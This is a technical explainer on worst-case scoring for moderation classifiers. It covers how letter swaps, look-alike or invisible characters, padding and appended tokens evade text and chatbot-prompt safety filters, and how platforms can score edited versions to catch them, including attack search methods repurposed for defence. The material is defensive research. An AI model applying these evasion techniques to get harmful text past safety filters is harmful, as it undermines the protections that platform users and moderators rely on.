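# Worst-case scoring for text classifiers: blocking harmful posts despite character and word edits

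## How small edits evade a text classifier, and what worst-case scoring does

Worst-case scoring makes automated content moderation harder to evade. A moderation classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful (abusive, threatening or fraudulent, say), and a platform can block any post for which the estimate is high enough. People can often lower the estimate for a harmful post with a small edit, such as swapping a letter or adding a word. With worst-case scoring, the platform also runs the classifier on slightly edited versions of each post, and uses the highest estimate to decide whether to block it. This catches more disguised insults, but also tends to block more innocent posts.

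The idea has no settled name. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, call their version erase-and-check. It screens chatbot prompts and rejects a prompt if a filter flags either the prompt or any version of it with some words erased. The term "certified confidence" comes from work on provable limits. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives a minimum that a classifier's confidence cannot fall below after any small change to an image. Other researchers use "robust classification" to mean that the label stays correct under every allowed change. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses that term for text classifiers, and *RS-Del* (2023) and *CERT-ED* (2024) prove results of this kind for texts that differ by a limited number of edits. The rule is older than most of these names. Jorgensen,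 Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, split each email into segments and treated it as spam if at least one segment was spam, so that spammers gained less by padding their messages with innocent words.

### From a post to a decision

Most current classifiers first split a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model learns a list of numbers for each token in training. To classify a text, it combines the lists for the text's tokens and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. This number is the harm score $s(x)$, the classifier's estimated probability that the text $x$ is harmful. The benign confidence is $1 - s(x)$. The platform picks a threshold $t$ and blocks a post $x$ when $s(x) \ge t$.

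Commercial classifiers often produce several scores at once. OpenAI's free moderation model returns an overall flag and a separate score for each of thirteen categories, from harassment to graphic violence (OpenAI, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, 2026). A tool documented in Mozilla.ai's *openai moderation guardrail* takes the highest of these scores and rejects the text if it exceeds a threshold, set to 0.5 by default. Lowering the threshold blocks more borderline content.

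Platforms can respond to a high score without blocking the post. Coral, a commenting system, warns users when a comment scores above its threshold and invites them to rewrite it. If the new version still exceeds the threshold, it goes to a human moderator. The warning also gives users a reason to try another spelling. Coral's documentation describes scores from the Perspective API, a toxicity scorer that appears in many older studies and will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policies rather than as automatic blocking decisions. Whether a platform removes a post or holds it for a moderator, it compares the score with the threshold in the same way.

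A threshold rule can err by letting a harmful post through, which is a miss, or by stopping a benign one, which is a wrongful block. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful posts that get through, and recall is one minus the miss rate. The wrongful-block rate, or false positive rate, is the share of benign posts that the platform blocks. Because the two rates are shares of different totals, a low wrongful-block rate can still mean many wrongful blocks when harmful posts are rare. If one post in two hundred is harmful, a wrongful-block rate of 1% stops about twice as many benign posts as there are harmful ones.

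### Why one changed character can lower the score

A classifier might give the mild insult "you are all losers" a harm score of 0.88, but give "you are all lozers", with one letter changed, only 0.41. (The scores in this example are invented.) With a threshold of 0.70, the platform would block the first and publish the second, although any reader takes them to mean the same thing.

Small edits evade a text classifier largely by changing the tokens it receives. A single wrong character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, so a classifier that has learned a strong link between the token for "losers" and harm may have learned little about the fragments of "lozers". *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokenizer affects language models, uses the typing error "doctro" for "doctor" as an example. Tokenizers that store whole words as single tokens tend to be affected most.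 Rabe (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, lists variants of the word "strawberry" that involve 22 distinct tokens, and points out that a model has to learn from data that all these sequences stand for one word. Across a variety of language tasks, *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that language models generally did better when the input contained no word broken into several tokens.

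In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2019) tested how disguising toxic comments affects classifiers and human readers. They altered toxic words in several ways, including scrambling letters and substituting lookalike characters, and padded the comments with harmless phrases. On Wikipedia comments, the recall of a classifier built on the language model BERT fell from 0.914 to 0.597, meaning it missed about 40% of toxic comments instead of about 9%. Ten human raters then scored a sample of 200 comments, half of them toxic, with each rater seeing either the original or the edited form of a comment. The toxicity scores for the two forms showed no statistically significant difference. With a sample of that size, the test could have missed a modest difference, but not one as large as the drop in the classifier's recall.

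Later detectors showed the same weakness. *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024) tested commercial services, general language models and purpose-trained classifiers, whose accuracy fell by 10 to 45 percentage points on edited text. On text with lookalike characters, OpenAI's moderation service at the time was right 50.77% of the time, close to chance.

Small edits do not always work, however. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) applied a set of them to text messages and found that a spam classifier's score mostly stayed high, and one edit made the spam easier to detect. The effect depends partly on which words are edited. *ContiGuard* (2026) notes that changing words unrelated to toxicity has little effect on a detector. It also depends on whether the classifier was trained on disguised text. Most toxicity datasets still contain none, according to the same paper,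 but *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a recent safety filter whose training data included more than 38,000 examples disguised in eight ways. Disguised posts still get past moderation on real platforms. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) collects 5,002 of them from shopping, social media and local-service sites, where users later reported them.

### The worst-case score

Call the harm score of the text as posted its plain score. Worst-case scoring replaces the plain score with the highest score in an edit set $N(x)$, which contains $x$ itself and every edited version of $x$ that the defender chooses to consider:

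$$W(x) = \max_{x' \in N(x)} s(x').$$

The platform blocks the post when $W(x) \ge t$, meaning that at least one version in its edit set scores at or above the threshold $t$.

A natural choice for $N(x)$ is the set of all texts within a given edit distance of $x$, where edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. This set grows quickly as the allowed distance increases. Even with only lowercase letters and the space, there are 981 texts within one character edit of "you are all lozers", counting the post itself.

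The same quantity often appears in terms of confidence. Since the benign confidence of a version is $b(x') = 1 - s(x')$,

$$W(x) = \max_{x' \in N(x)} \bigl(1 - b(x')\bigr) = 1 - \min_{x' \in N(x)} b(x').$$

The version of a post with the highest harm score also has the lowest benign confidence, so the worst-case score equals one minus the minimum benign confidence. Blocking posts whose worst-case score is at least 0.70 is therefore the same as blocking posts whose minimum benign confidence is at most 0.30.

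"Minimum confidence" is ambiguous, and misreading it weakens the filter. An engineer might take it to mean the minimum harm score across the edit set, and block a post only when that minimum reaches the threshold. The edit set includes the post itself, so the minimum can never exceed the plain score. The filter would still let through everything it let through before, along with any harmful post that has a small edit scoring below the threshold. Small edits often do score that low, so the platform would lose much of the protection it already had.

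The minimum confidence in the predicted label also has a legitimate use. To compute it, the platform labels the post harmful or benign by its plain score, then finds the lowest probability the classifier gives that label anywhere in the edit set. If the plain label is benign, the result is again the minimum benign confidence. If the plain label is harmful, the result is the minimum harm score, and a low value means that a small edit would flip the decision. A low value is therefore a reason to have a person review the post, but not to publish it.

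A classifier's plain confidence score is a poor guide to which posts moderators should review. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) found, in an experiment on spam from the Enron email collection, that the classifier mislabeled 90% of the edited messages with confidence above 0.9. Moderators who reviewed only messages near the threshold would have seen few of them.

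Worst-case scoring also differs from the worst case that researchers use to train and test models. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) defines a model's robust loss as its largest error over a set of altered versions of an example. Computing that error requires the correct label, because the worst version of a harmful text is the one with the lowest harm score, while the worst version of a benign text is the one with the highest. A platform deciding about a new post doesn't have the correct label, so worst-case scoring always looks for the version with the highest harm score. The justification is that, as Kumar and colleagues argue, users have little reason to make a safe text look harmful, since the system would then reject it.

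Taking the maximum score is a strict choice. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead average the scores of reworded versions, so no single version determines the result.

### The basic guarantee and its price

Suppose someone writes a harmful text $x$, edits it, and posts the edited text $y$. If the original scores at least $t$ and lies in the edit set of the edited text, the platform blocks the edited text too. The proof takes three lines:

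1. The original $x$ belongs to $N(y)$, and $W(y)$ is the highest score in $N(y)$, so $W(y) \ge s(x)$.
2. By assumption, $s(x) \ge t$.
3. Therefore $W(y) \ge t$, and the platform blocks $y$.

The argument holds regardless of how the author found the edit or how much the author knows about the classifier. The platform also doesn't need to know which version was the original.

Kumar and colleagues prove a special case, in which the attacker appends up to $d$ tokens to a harmful prompt. Their defence, erase-and-check, removes one token from the end, then two, and so on up to $d$, and runs a filter on each version. One of these versions must be the original prompt, so the researchers can measure the protection without staging an attack. Their filter based on the language model Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 unedited harmful prompts, so erase-and-check will catch at least 92% of the same prompts, on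 average, after any addition of up to $d$ tokens at the end.

The condition requires the original to lie in the edit set of the text that arrives, because the defender starts from that text. With edit distance, the direction makes no difference, because if two edits turn $x$ into $y$, two edits turn $y$ back into $x$. Direction does matter with erase-and-check, because erasing tokens undoes additions but cannot restore a letter that the author deleted or changed.

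The other condition is that the classifier catches the original. Worst-case scoring adds no knowledge of what counts as harmful, so if an insult scores low in plain spelling, there is no guarantee of catching it in any spelling. This matters less than it might seem because, as Chai and colleagues point out, nobody needs to disguise a post that already gets through. The guarantee also requires the true maximum score over the edit set, or an upper bound on it. If the platform scores only a sample of the versions, the sample may leave out the original.

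Worst-case scoring can wrongly block more benign posts than the plain score does. Every edit set contains the post itself, so $W(x) \ge s(x)$ for every post. At an unchanged threshold, worst-case scoring therefore blocks everything that the plain score blocks, and possibly more. Each additional block lowers the miss rate if the post is harmful and raises the wrongful-block rate if it is benign. Enlarging the edit set can increase both effects, since a maximum over more versions cannot be lower. Kumar and colleagues offer no guarantee for safe prompts, and they saw this effect in their tests. The Llama 2 filter's accuracy on safe prompts dropped faster when the defence had more versions to check, because each one was another chance of a false alarm. A platform can raise the threshold to block fewer benign posts, but this may cause new misses and weakens the guarantee, which then covers only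 originals that reach the higher threshold.

### A worked example

The invented classifier still has a threshold of 0.70, and the edit set contains every text within one character edit of the post. Besides the insult and its misspelling, the classifier now scores two other posts. In one, a sales manager congratulates the team with "you are all closers", meaning they are good at closing deals. In the other, a colleague writes "see you at lunch".

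| Post | Plain score | Worst-case score | Decision by plain score | Decision by worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| you are all losers | 0.88 | 0.90 | block | block |
| you are all lozers | 0.41 | 0.88 | publish (a miss) | block |
| you are all closers | 0.06 | 0.88 | publish | block (wrongful) |
| see you at lunch | 0.02 | 0.09 | publish | publish |

Changing the "z" in "lozers" to an "s" gives "you are all losers", which scores 0.88, so the platform now blocks the misspelt insult, as guaranteed. But deleting the "c" from "closers" gives the same sentence, so the manager's compliment also scores 0.88 and the platform blocks it too.

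Real language has many such neighbours. Kurita and colleagues give the example of "duck", an ordinary word that is also a common disguise for a profanity. A reader can tell which one the writer meant only from the context.

Raising the threshold enough to allow the compliment would also allow the insult, because the same sentence is the most harmful version of both, so their worst-case scores are identical. Their plain scores differ (0.41 and 0.06), but worst-case scoring keeps only the maximum score across each post's possible edits. To separate the two posts, the platform would have to choose a narrower edit set, such as one that alters only words missing from a dictionary, or also use the plain score when deciding which posts to block and which to send to a moderator.

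## Choosing which edits to defend against

Worst-case scoring protects only against the edits the platform has planned for. If the edit set covers only one changed letter, an insult with two changed letters can still get through. A larger set catches more disguised posts, but scoring takes longer, and more innocent posts are within the allowed edits of a harmful text.

People disguise posts by changing single characters or whole words. The table gives a harmless example of each common kind of edit, along with the edit that reverses it.

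| Edit by the author | Example | Edit that reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute a character | "Hello" becomes "Hallo" | Substitute the original character |
| Insert a character | "Hello" becomes "Helloo" | Delete a character |
| Delete a character | "Hello" becomes "Helo" | Insert a character |
| Swap two neighbouring characters | "weather" becomes "waether" | Swap them back |
| Use a look-alike character | "Hello" becomes "He1lo", with the digit 1 | Substitute the ordinary letter |
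| Insert an invisible character | "Hello" looks the same but contains a zero-width space | Delete the invisible character |
| Substitute a word | "see you at lunch" becomes "see you at noon" | Substitute the original word |
| Insert a word | "see you at lunch" becomes "see you all at lunch" | Delete a word |
| Delete a word | "see you at lunch" becomes "see you lunch" | Insert a word |

Look-alike and invisible characters are special cases of substitution and insertion that readers may not notice. The Cyrillic "а" looks like the Latin "a", but computers store them as different characters. *TokSuite* tested both tricks on language models answering simple quiz questions. Look-alikes reduced accuracy in English by an average of 11%, relative to the unedited questions. Invisible characters reduced it by 24% in Farsi and made almost no difference in Chinese. Farsi writers also use invisible characters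 legitimately, to control how letters join, so a platform can't assume that every one is meant to evade the classifier.

### Edit distance over characters and tokens

A platform can state how much editing it defends against as an edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of "Hallo", "Helloo" and "Helo", which are each at distance 1 from "Hello", and "Haloo", which is at distance 2. Like many papers, it calls this the Levenshtein distance, but *On the size of error ball in DNA storage channels* (2024) uses that name for a distance that counts only insertions and deletions, so a substitution counts as two edits.

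Edit distance has no separate operation for swapping adjacent characters. Turning "weather" into "waether" takes two substitutions, so a platform that allows for only one edit will miss it. The platform can fix this by adding swaps to its list of operations, which takes little extra computation because a post of $n$ characters has only $n-1$ adjacent pairs.

The same definition works for tokens. *CERT-ED* counts edits to whole words, separated by spaces, rather than to the tokens the classifier reads. The distinction matters because one character edit can change several of those tokens. According to *TokSuite*, the Llama 3.2 language model's tokenizer stores "doctor" as a single token but splits the typo "doctro" into "do", "ct" and "ro". The typo therefore counts as one edit in words, two in characters, and three in Llama's tokens (a substitution and two insertions). GPT-4o's tokenizer splits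 "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", which makes two token edits.

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured how many tokens an edit changes across five families of tokenizers. In text with a tenth of its characters or words altered, one character edit changed between 2.7 and 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. A platform that defended against only one token change would therefore miss many single-letter disguises. Counting character and word edits is safer because those are the changes people make.

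Defending against character edits doesn't fully cover word edits, or vice versa. Splitting "Hello" into "Hell o" takes only one character edit, inserting a space, but it counts as two word edits, replacing "Hello" with "Hell" and inserting "o". A platform that wants to defend against both can combine a set of character edits with a set of word edits.

### Undoing the author's edits

The guarantee holds only if the edit set contains the reverse of the edits the post's author made. *CERT-ED* builds this in by defining the set around a text $x$ as every text that at most $r$ edits can turn into $x$. When the author can use only some kinds of edit, the computation needed to score the set depends heavily on which kinds.

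Suppose an author adds one word to a harmful post, bringing it to 20 words. The platform can recover the original by trying only 20 deletions. If the author instead removes a word and leaves 20, the platform has to try every word in its vocabulary at each of 21 places. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, that makes about a million versions. Many platforms could reasonably leave these insertions out, because a harmful post that loses its key word often stops being harmful.

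When an author replaces a letter with a look-alike, the platform has fewer options to try than the author had. The author can choose from more than 150,000 characters in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character. The platform only has to try the ordinary letters that the strange character resembles, which may be one or two. A masked letter is more work, because the asterisk in "y*ur" could stand for any letter.

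One reverse edit can also remove a lot of text. In *MTTM*, a 2023 study of how people evade moderation software, Wang, Huang and colleagues describe advertisements surrounded by unrelated sentences. The padding may add hundreds of characters, too many for a platform to search by edit distance, but the platform can instead score every unbroken run of sentences in the post. A post of ten sentences has 55 such runs, and one of them is the advertisement alone. Jorgensen and colleagues' spam filter similarly judged an email by its segments.

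### How many versions there are to score

For a post of $n$ characters written in an alphabet of $k$ characters, including the space and punctuation, the number of texts exactly one edit away is the sum of three counts.

- **Substitutions:** each of the $n$ characters can become any of $k-1$ others, which gives $n(k-1)$ texts.
- **Insertions:** there are $n+1$ places for a new character and $k$ characters to choose from, but some choices give the same text. Adding an "l" just before or just after the "l" in "help" produces "hellp" either way. There is one such duplicate for each existing character, which leaves $(n+1)k - n = 1 + (n+1)(k-1)$ texts.
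- **Deletions:** there are at most $n$, and fewer if the post has double letters, since deleting either "l" from "Hello" gives "Helo".

For a post of 100 characters and an alphabet of 96 (the 95 printable characters of basic English text and the line break), this gives 9,500 substitutions, 9,596 insertions and at most 100 deletions, for a total of at most 19,196 edited texts, plus the post itself. A platform that only needs to undo insertions can consider deletions alone, which leaves about 100 versions to score.

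Allowing a second edit multiplies the work by several thousand. A formula in *On the Fixed-Length-Burst Levenshtein Ball with Unit Radius* (2025) gives the number of texts that result from two insertions:

$$1 + (n+2)(k-1) + \binom{n+2}{2}(k-1)^2.$$

With an alphabet of 96 characters, two insertions can turn a 100-character post into 46,497,466 different texts. Up to two substitutions give another 44,683,251. The number for one insertion and one substitution depends on the post, but *Minimum size of insertion/deletion/substitution balls* (2025) shows that it is smallest for a post that repeats a single character, which still has 45,585,846. These three groups contain texts of different lengths, so they don't overlap, and any 100-character post has at least 136 million versions within two edits. An upper bound from Abad Rocamora and colleagues gives 388 million. A classifier that scored 1,000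 texts a second would need 19 seconds to score every version within one edit and at least 38 hours for two.

Word substitutions are easier to contain if the platform keeps a short list of candidates for each word. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, bound the number of versions with at most $r$ changed words in a text of $n$ words by

$$\binom{n}{r}v^r,$$

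where $v$ is the largest number of candidates for any word, counting the word itself. In a 20-word post with ten candidates per word, changing any number of words gives $10^{20}$ versions. With at most two changes, there are no more than 19,000, about as many as for a single character edit in the earlier example.

### When harmful and benign texts are too close

More computing power can't help if a benign text is itself a lightly edited harmful one. Suppose a platform wants a rule that blocks every harmful post even after $r$ edits, and never blocks a benign post. No such rule exists unless every benign text is more than $r$ edits from every harmful text:

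1. Suppose a harmful text $h$ and a benign text $b$ are at most $r$ edits apart.
2. An author can then turn $h$ into $b$ with at most $r$ edits, so the rule must block $b$.
3. But $b$ is benign, so the rule must not block it, which is a contradiction.

This separation condition applies to any rule that decides from the text alone, and to a human moderator who sees only the post. It is also sufficient in principle, because worst-case scoring over all texts within $r$ edits meets both demands if the condition holds and a perfect classifier scores every harmful text 1 and every benign text 0.

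The argument also gives a lower bound on the wrongful-block rate when the condition fails. A rule that catches every harmful post after $r$ edits must block every benign post within $r$ edits of a harmful text, so its wrongful-block rate is at least the share of benign posts that lie that close. One such post is the compliment "you are all closers" from the earlier example.

Innocent users make typing errors too. If the platform also wants to let through benign posts with up to $r$ errors, harmful and benign texts must be more than $2r$ edits apart. For example, "you are all mosers" could be the insult "you are all losers" with one letter changed, or a mistyped "you are all movers", addressed to a removal firm's staff. The two originals are two edits apart, and the misspelling is one edit from each.

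The word "duck" fails the test in two ways. It is one substitution away from a profanity, so on a platform that bans profanity, a rule that catches the banned word after any single edit must also block a post consisting only of "duck". People also use "duck" to disguise the profanity, so the same text can be harmful in one post and benign in another, and no edit set can separate the two. In a longer post, the surrounding words help, since "the ducks are back on the pond" is clearly about birds. But a classifier that reacts strongly to the profanity may still give a high score to that sentence with one letter changed, and worst-case scoring would then block the original.

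Deleting one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. "Never hit a child" is good advice, but without "never" it encourages violence. Removing that word takes one word edit, or six character edits counting the space. A platform that allows for only one or two character edits can therefore tell the two sentences apart, but one that tries deleting each word will score "hit a child" and block the advice.

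The platform could exempt words such as "never" and "not" from deletion, but it would then lose the guarantee against authors who pad harmful posts with those words. *CERT-ED*, which classifies texts after deleting random words, reports its largest loss of accuracy on film reviews, where accuracy fell from 93.47% to 88.26%. The paper suggests that the presence or absence of a word like "not" matters more in those reviews.

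How often benign posts come this close to harmful ones depends on the subject. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter for chatbot prompts whose training data includes a generated benign counterpart for every subcategory of harm. Each counterpart keeps the topic and the risky vocabulary but has a legitimate purpose, such as teaching or journalism. Many such pairs are probably more than a few edits apart, so a classifier that defends against a small set of edits need not confuse them. The risk grows as the platform defends against more edits, and is greatest for short posts, in which one edit changes a large part of the text.

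### Edits that readers notice

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that attackers often don't need to hide their changes from people, although much research on deceiving classifiers assumes they do. They distinguish changes that people can't detect from changes that only preserve the content. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the video obviously, because viewers will put up with it as long as they can still follow the fight.

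A disguised post usually stays close to the original, because its author needs readers to understand the message but may not mind if they notice the edits. Unnoticeable edits matter more where a person checks the text for tampering. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people for *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* and concluded that existing attacks were impractical in such settings. This doesn't mean the attacks are impractical against posts that only a classifier checks.

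The need to be understood still limits how far an author can go. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, studied this limit with 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation. They disguised up to five important words in each sentence, using seven strategies, and asked language models both to detect the misinformation and to recover the original words. Hiding half of the statements from GPT-4o-mini took an average of 2.7 code words, but a single code word prevented the model from recovering the original in 60% of cases. The model could usually recover misspelt words, but it still flagged more than 80% of the statements when five words were misspelt.

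These results suggest that the edits easiest for readers to decode are also the easiest for a capable model. However, the researchers tested comprehension on models rather than people, and members of a community often know code words that a model can't interpret. Smaller classifiers can also be much more sensitive to misspellings, as Kurita and colleagues found with BERT. A platform should therefore defend against edits that look clumsy or obvious, and limit how much editing it considers to what its own users can still read.

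### Choosing a small set from observed evasion

A platform can collect the disguises that people actually use and include the edits that reverse them, instead of trying every possible edit. Wang and colleagues examined 2,000 English and Chinese messages from social media, online shopping and text-message spam. Annotators judged 1,476 of them toxic and 121 deliberately altered to evade moderation. The shares in the table add to more than 100%, presumably because some messages combined several disguises.

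| Disguise | Harmless example | Share of the 121 messages | How the platform can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word or spelling that sounds alike | "nite" for "night" | 36.4% | List of similar-sounding words |
| Abbreviation | "ASAP" | 15.7% | List of abbreviations |
| Another language | "hola" for "hello" | 14.9% | Bilingual word list |
| Extra characters | "H\*\*elll\*o" | 13.2% | Character deletions |
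| Look-alike character | "1" for "l" | 12.3% | Table of look-alikes |
| Masked character | "y\*ur" | 7.4% | Letter substitutions |
| Split word | "Hell o" | 6.6% | Deletion of a space |
| Character split in two | "VV" for "W" | 5.0% | Table of look-alikes |
| Swapped characters | "waether" | 4.1% | Swaps |
| Harmless padding | Unrelated sentences around an advertisement | 2.5% | Runs of sentences |
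| Two characters merged | "Eam" for "Earn" | 0.8% | Table of look-alikes |

A set containing every single-character edit would fit this evidence badly. It would include thousands of versions with letter changes that nobody is likely to make, but miss most abbreviations and translations. It would catch "dye" for "die", which is one edit away, but not "nite" for "night", which is three. Short lists of word substitutions would cover more of the observed disguises with less computation. The exact share of each kind of disguise is uncertain with only 121 altered messages, and it will differ between platforms.

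Misspellings generated by software are a poor substitute for observed ones. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, listed the misspellings of offensive words that several attack programs could produce and looked for them in real comments. For TextBugger, a program designed to imitate human typing errors, they found 51.6% of its versions of five common swear words on Reddit, counting only spellings used by at least 50 people. In a collection of 34 million news comments, they found just 7.1% of its versions of some 3,000 offensive words. For another program, DeepWordBug, the shares were 0% and 0.27%. People more often repeated letters, added hyphens, capitalized part of a word or chose a spelling with a similar sound. (*NoisyHate*, a test set built from such human-written disguises, sorts them into five strategies.)

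Le and colleagues also show how to automatically collect disguised spellings that people actually use. Their program gives each word a code based on its sound, treating look-alike characters as the letters they resemble, and groups words with the same code. It then keeps only spellings within a chosen edit distance of the target word. From more than 18 million sentences, it extracted over 600,000 variants, such as "republikan" for "republican" and "dirrrty" for "dirty". They built it to attack classifiers, but a platform could use the same groups to look up the few ordinary words that a strange spelling might stand for. Anyone can create a new variant by repeating another letter, so the list will never be complete and works best alongside general rules such as deleting repeated letters.

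A platform can narrow the set further by altering only words that are missing from a dictionary. For "you are all lozers", it would score a handful of versions instead of 981, with words such as "losers", "lovers" and "lowers". It would also leave "closers" unchanged, so it would publish the sales manager's compliment. But the guarantee would no longer cover disguises that are real words, such as "duck" or "dye".

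The right set of edits also depends on the language. Spacing in Korean is flexible, and writers can vary the form of a word without obscuring its meaning. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) therefore includes disguises based on sound, appearance, transliteration and sentence structure. An edit set designed for English would miss many of these.

Some disguises fall outside any small edit set. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) studied Chinese posts about romance games on the social network Weibo and found that nearly 40% of toxic passages used some form of disguise. Community slang and memes accounted for 26.49% of toxic passages, while similar-sounding or similar-looking characters accounted for 5.03%. Editing a slang term character by character won't reveal its meaning. The platform has to retrain its classifier to recognize the term or add a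 substitution that replaces it with plain words.

People can also split a harmful message across several posts. Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, collected about two million chat messages from four games on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. They also studied 94 users whose messages the platform had previously filtered. These users tried alternative spellings and code words, and they split sentences across several messages. Scoring edited versions of each message separately can't restore the missing parts, but a platform could join a user's most recent messages and score the combined text.

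The same users tested the filter and refined their disguises after it blocked them, so a list drawn from past posts soon becomes outdated. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* proposes a weekly update in which software collects frequent new terms, a language model classifies them as toxic or not in context, and people review the results.

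## Searching the edits for the highest harm score

Once a platform has chosen its edit set, it has to find the highest harm score among the versions of the post in that set. The direct way is to run the classifier on every version.

1. Score the post as written, and block it at once if it reaches the threshold.
2. Generate the edited versions, remove duplicates and put the likeliest disguises first.
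3. Score the versions in batches, since the hardware can process many short texts at the same time.
4. After each batch, keep the highest score so far.
5. Block the post as soon as one version reaches the threshold. If no version does, publish it.

Stopping early doesn't affect the decision, because further versions can only raise the maximum. But it leaves the exact worst-case score unknown, so a platform that ranks posts for its moderators by this score has to finish the search.

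Early stopping also saves little computing, because most posts are benign and a search stops early only if a version reaches the threshold. With "you are all lozers", the search can stop when it reaches "losers", but with "see you at lunch" it has to score every version. A 100-character post has about 19,000 versions within one character edit. At 1,000 texts a second for each copy of the classifier, a platform that receives a million such posts a day would need about 220 copies running constantly.

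### Searches that skip most versions

Researchers developed most of the less compute-intensive searches to attack classifiers. An attacker starts with a text that the classifier labels correctly and looks for edits that lower its confidence in that label. A defender can use the same methods to look for edits that raise a post's harm score.

A greedy search scores every version of the post that is one edit away, keeps the version with the highest score, and repeats from that version. Beam search keeps several of the highest-scoring versions at each step instead of one. A faster kind of greedy search first ranks the words by importance, for example by deleting each in turn and measuring how much the score changes. It then tries replacements for the most important word, keeps the best one, and moves on to the next word.

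Suppose a post has 20 words with nine possible replacements each, and its author may have changed up to two of them. An exhaustive search has to score 15,571 texts: the post itself, 180 versions with one change and 15,390 with two. A random search that scores 500 of these has only a 3% chance of including the original wording. The table shows how many classifier calls some other searches need. It also gives results from *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020), which used these searches to change how a BERT classifier labelled Yelp reviews by replacing words with others of similar meaning.

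| Search | Calls in the 20-word example | Yelp reviews whose label it changed | Average calls per changed review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 15,571 | not tested | not tested |
| Beam search, keeping 8 versions | 1,549 | 95.6% | 19,810 |
| Greedy | 352 | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 39 | 91.9% | 364 |
| Greedy, words ranked by gradient | 19, plus a gradient calculation | 77.6% | 189 |
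| Greedy, words in random order | 19 | 72.3% | 279 |

Ranking words by deletion worked almost as well on these reviews as the full greedy search and used a tenth as many calls. But on a set of shorter film reviews, it changed only 53.6% of the labels, compared with 78.6% for the full search. The full search needed only 214 calls there, so it is probably the better choice for short posts. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two. Their average call counts include only successful searches, which stop early, so a defender should expect to need more calls on benign posts.

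A platform that runs its own classifier can also use gradients, which estimate how the score would respond to small changes in the numbers that represent each token. Let $x^{(k)}$ be the post with its $k$-th word blanked out, and let $b$ be the benign confidence. The estimated logarithm of the benign confidence after filling the blank with the word $w$ is

$$\log b(x^{(k)}) + g_k \cdot (e_w - e_{\text{blank}}),$$

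where $e_w$ and $e_{\text{blank}}$ are the lists of numbers for the word and the blank, and $g_k$ is the gradient of $\log b(x^{(k)})$ with respect to $e_{\text{blank}}$. One gradient calculation for each position therefore gives estimates for every word in the vocabulary. The search then scores the versions with the lowest estimates first.

*Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to find single-word replacements that change a classifier's label. After a set number of consecutive failures, the search switches to words that have already changed the labels of many similar texts. Trying all of the roughly 30,000 words in every position took 720 seconds per text for news stories and 415 seconds for film reviews. The guided search came close to the exhaustive result in much less time. A simpler variant, which calculates one gradient for the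 whole text without blanking out any words, was less accurate for the same computing time. None of this works with a commercial service that returns only scores, though ranking words by deletion still works there.

### How Charmer chooses where to edit

Abad Rocamora and colleagues developed a similar shortcut for character edits. Their attack program, Charmer, first looks for the places in a text where an edit has the most effect. A text of $n$ characters has $2n+1$ places to edit: the characters, the gaps between them and the two ends. Charmer puts a space in each place in turn, or deletes the character if it is already a space, and records the classifier's response. It then tries every character, as well as deletion, at the 20 places with the strongest effect. It keeps the best version and repeats the process for the next edit.

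For a 100-character post and an alphabet of 96 characters, Charmer makes 201 calls to find the places to edit and at most 1,940 to try the edits. The total is at most 2,141, about a ninth of the number for an exhaustive search. For two edits, Charmer makes about 4,300 calls, while an exhaustive search makes at least 136 million.

The researchers varied the number of places the attack kept on film-review sentences, which had 214 possible places on average. Keeping more places made the attack succeed more often, but the gains were small beyond 20. Choosing places by this test worked much better than choosing them at random and added about a quarter of a second. A faster version that keeps only one place changed the label for 95.9% of news stories instead of 98.5%, and took 3.1 seconds instead of 8.7.

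These results may not carry over to defence. An attacker can break a word the classifier recognizes with almost any edit, but a defender repairing a disguised word may need one particular letter in one particular place. Putting a space in place of the "z" in "lozers" gives "lo ers", which may score no higher than before, so Charmer's test could discard the place where the repair is needed. Ranking words by deletion has the same problem if deleting the disguised word barely changes the score. A defender could instead start with places in words that are missing from a dictionary, or with characters that have ordinary look-alikes.

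### What an incomplete search can miss

An incomplete search can only underestimate the worst-case score. If $S(x)$ contains the versions that the platform actually scores, then

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} s(x') \le \max_{x' \in N(x)} s(x') = W(x).$$

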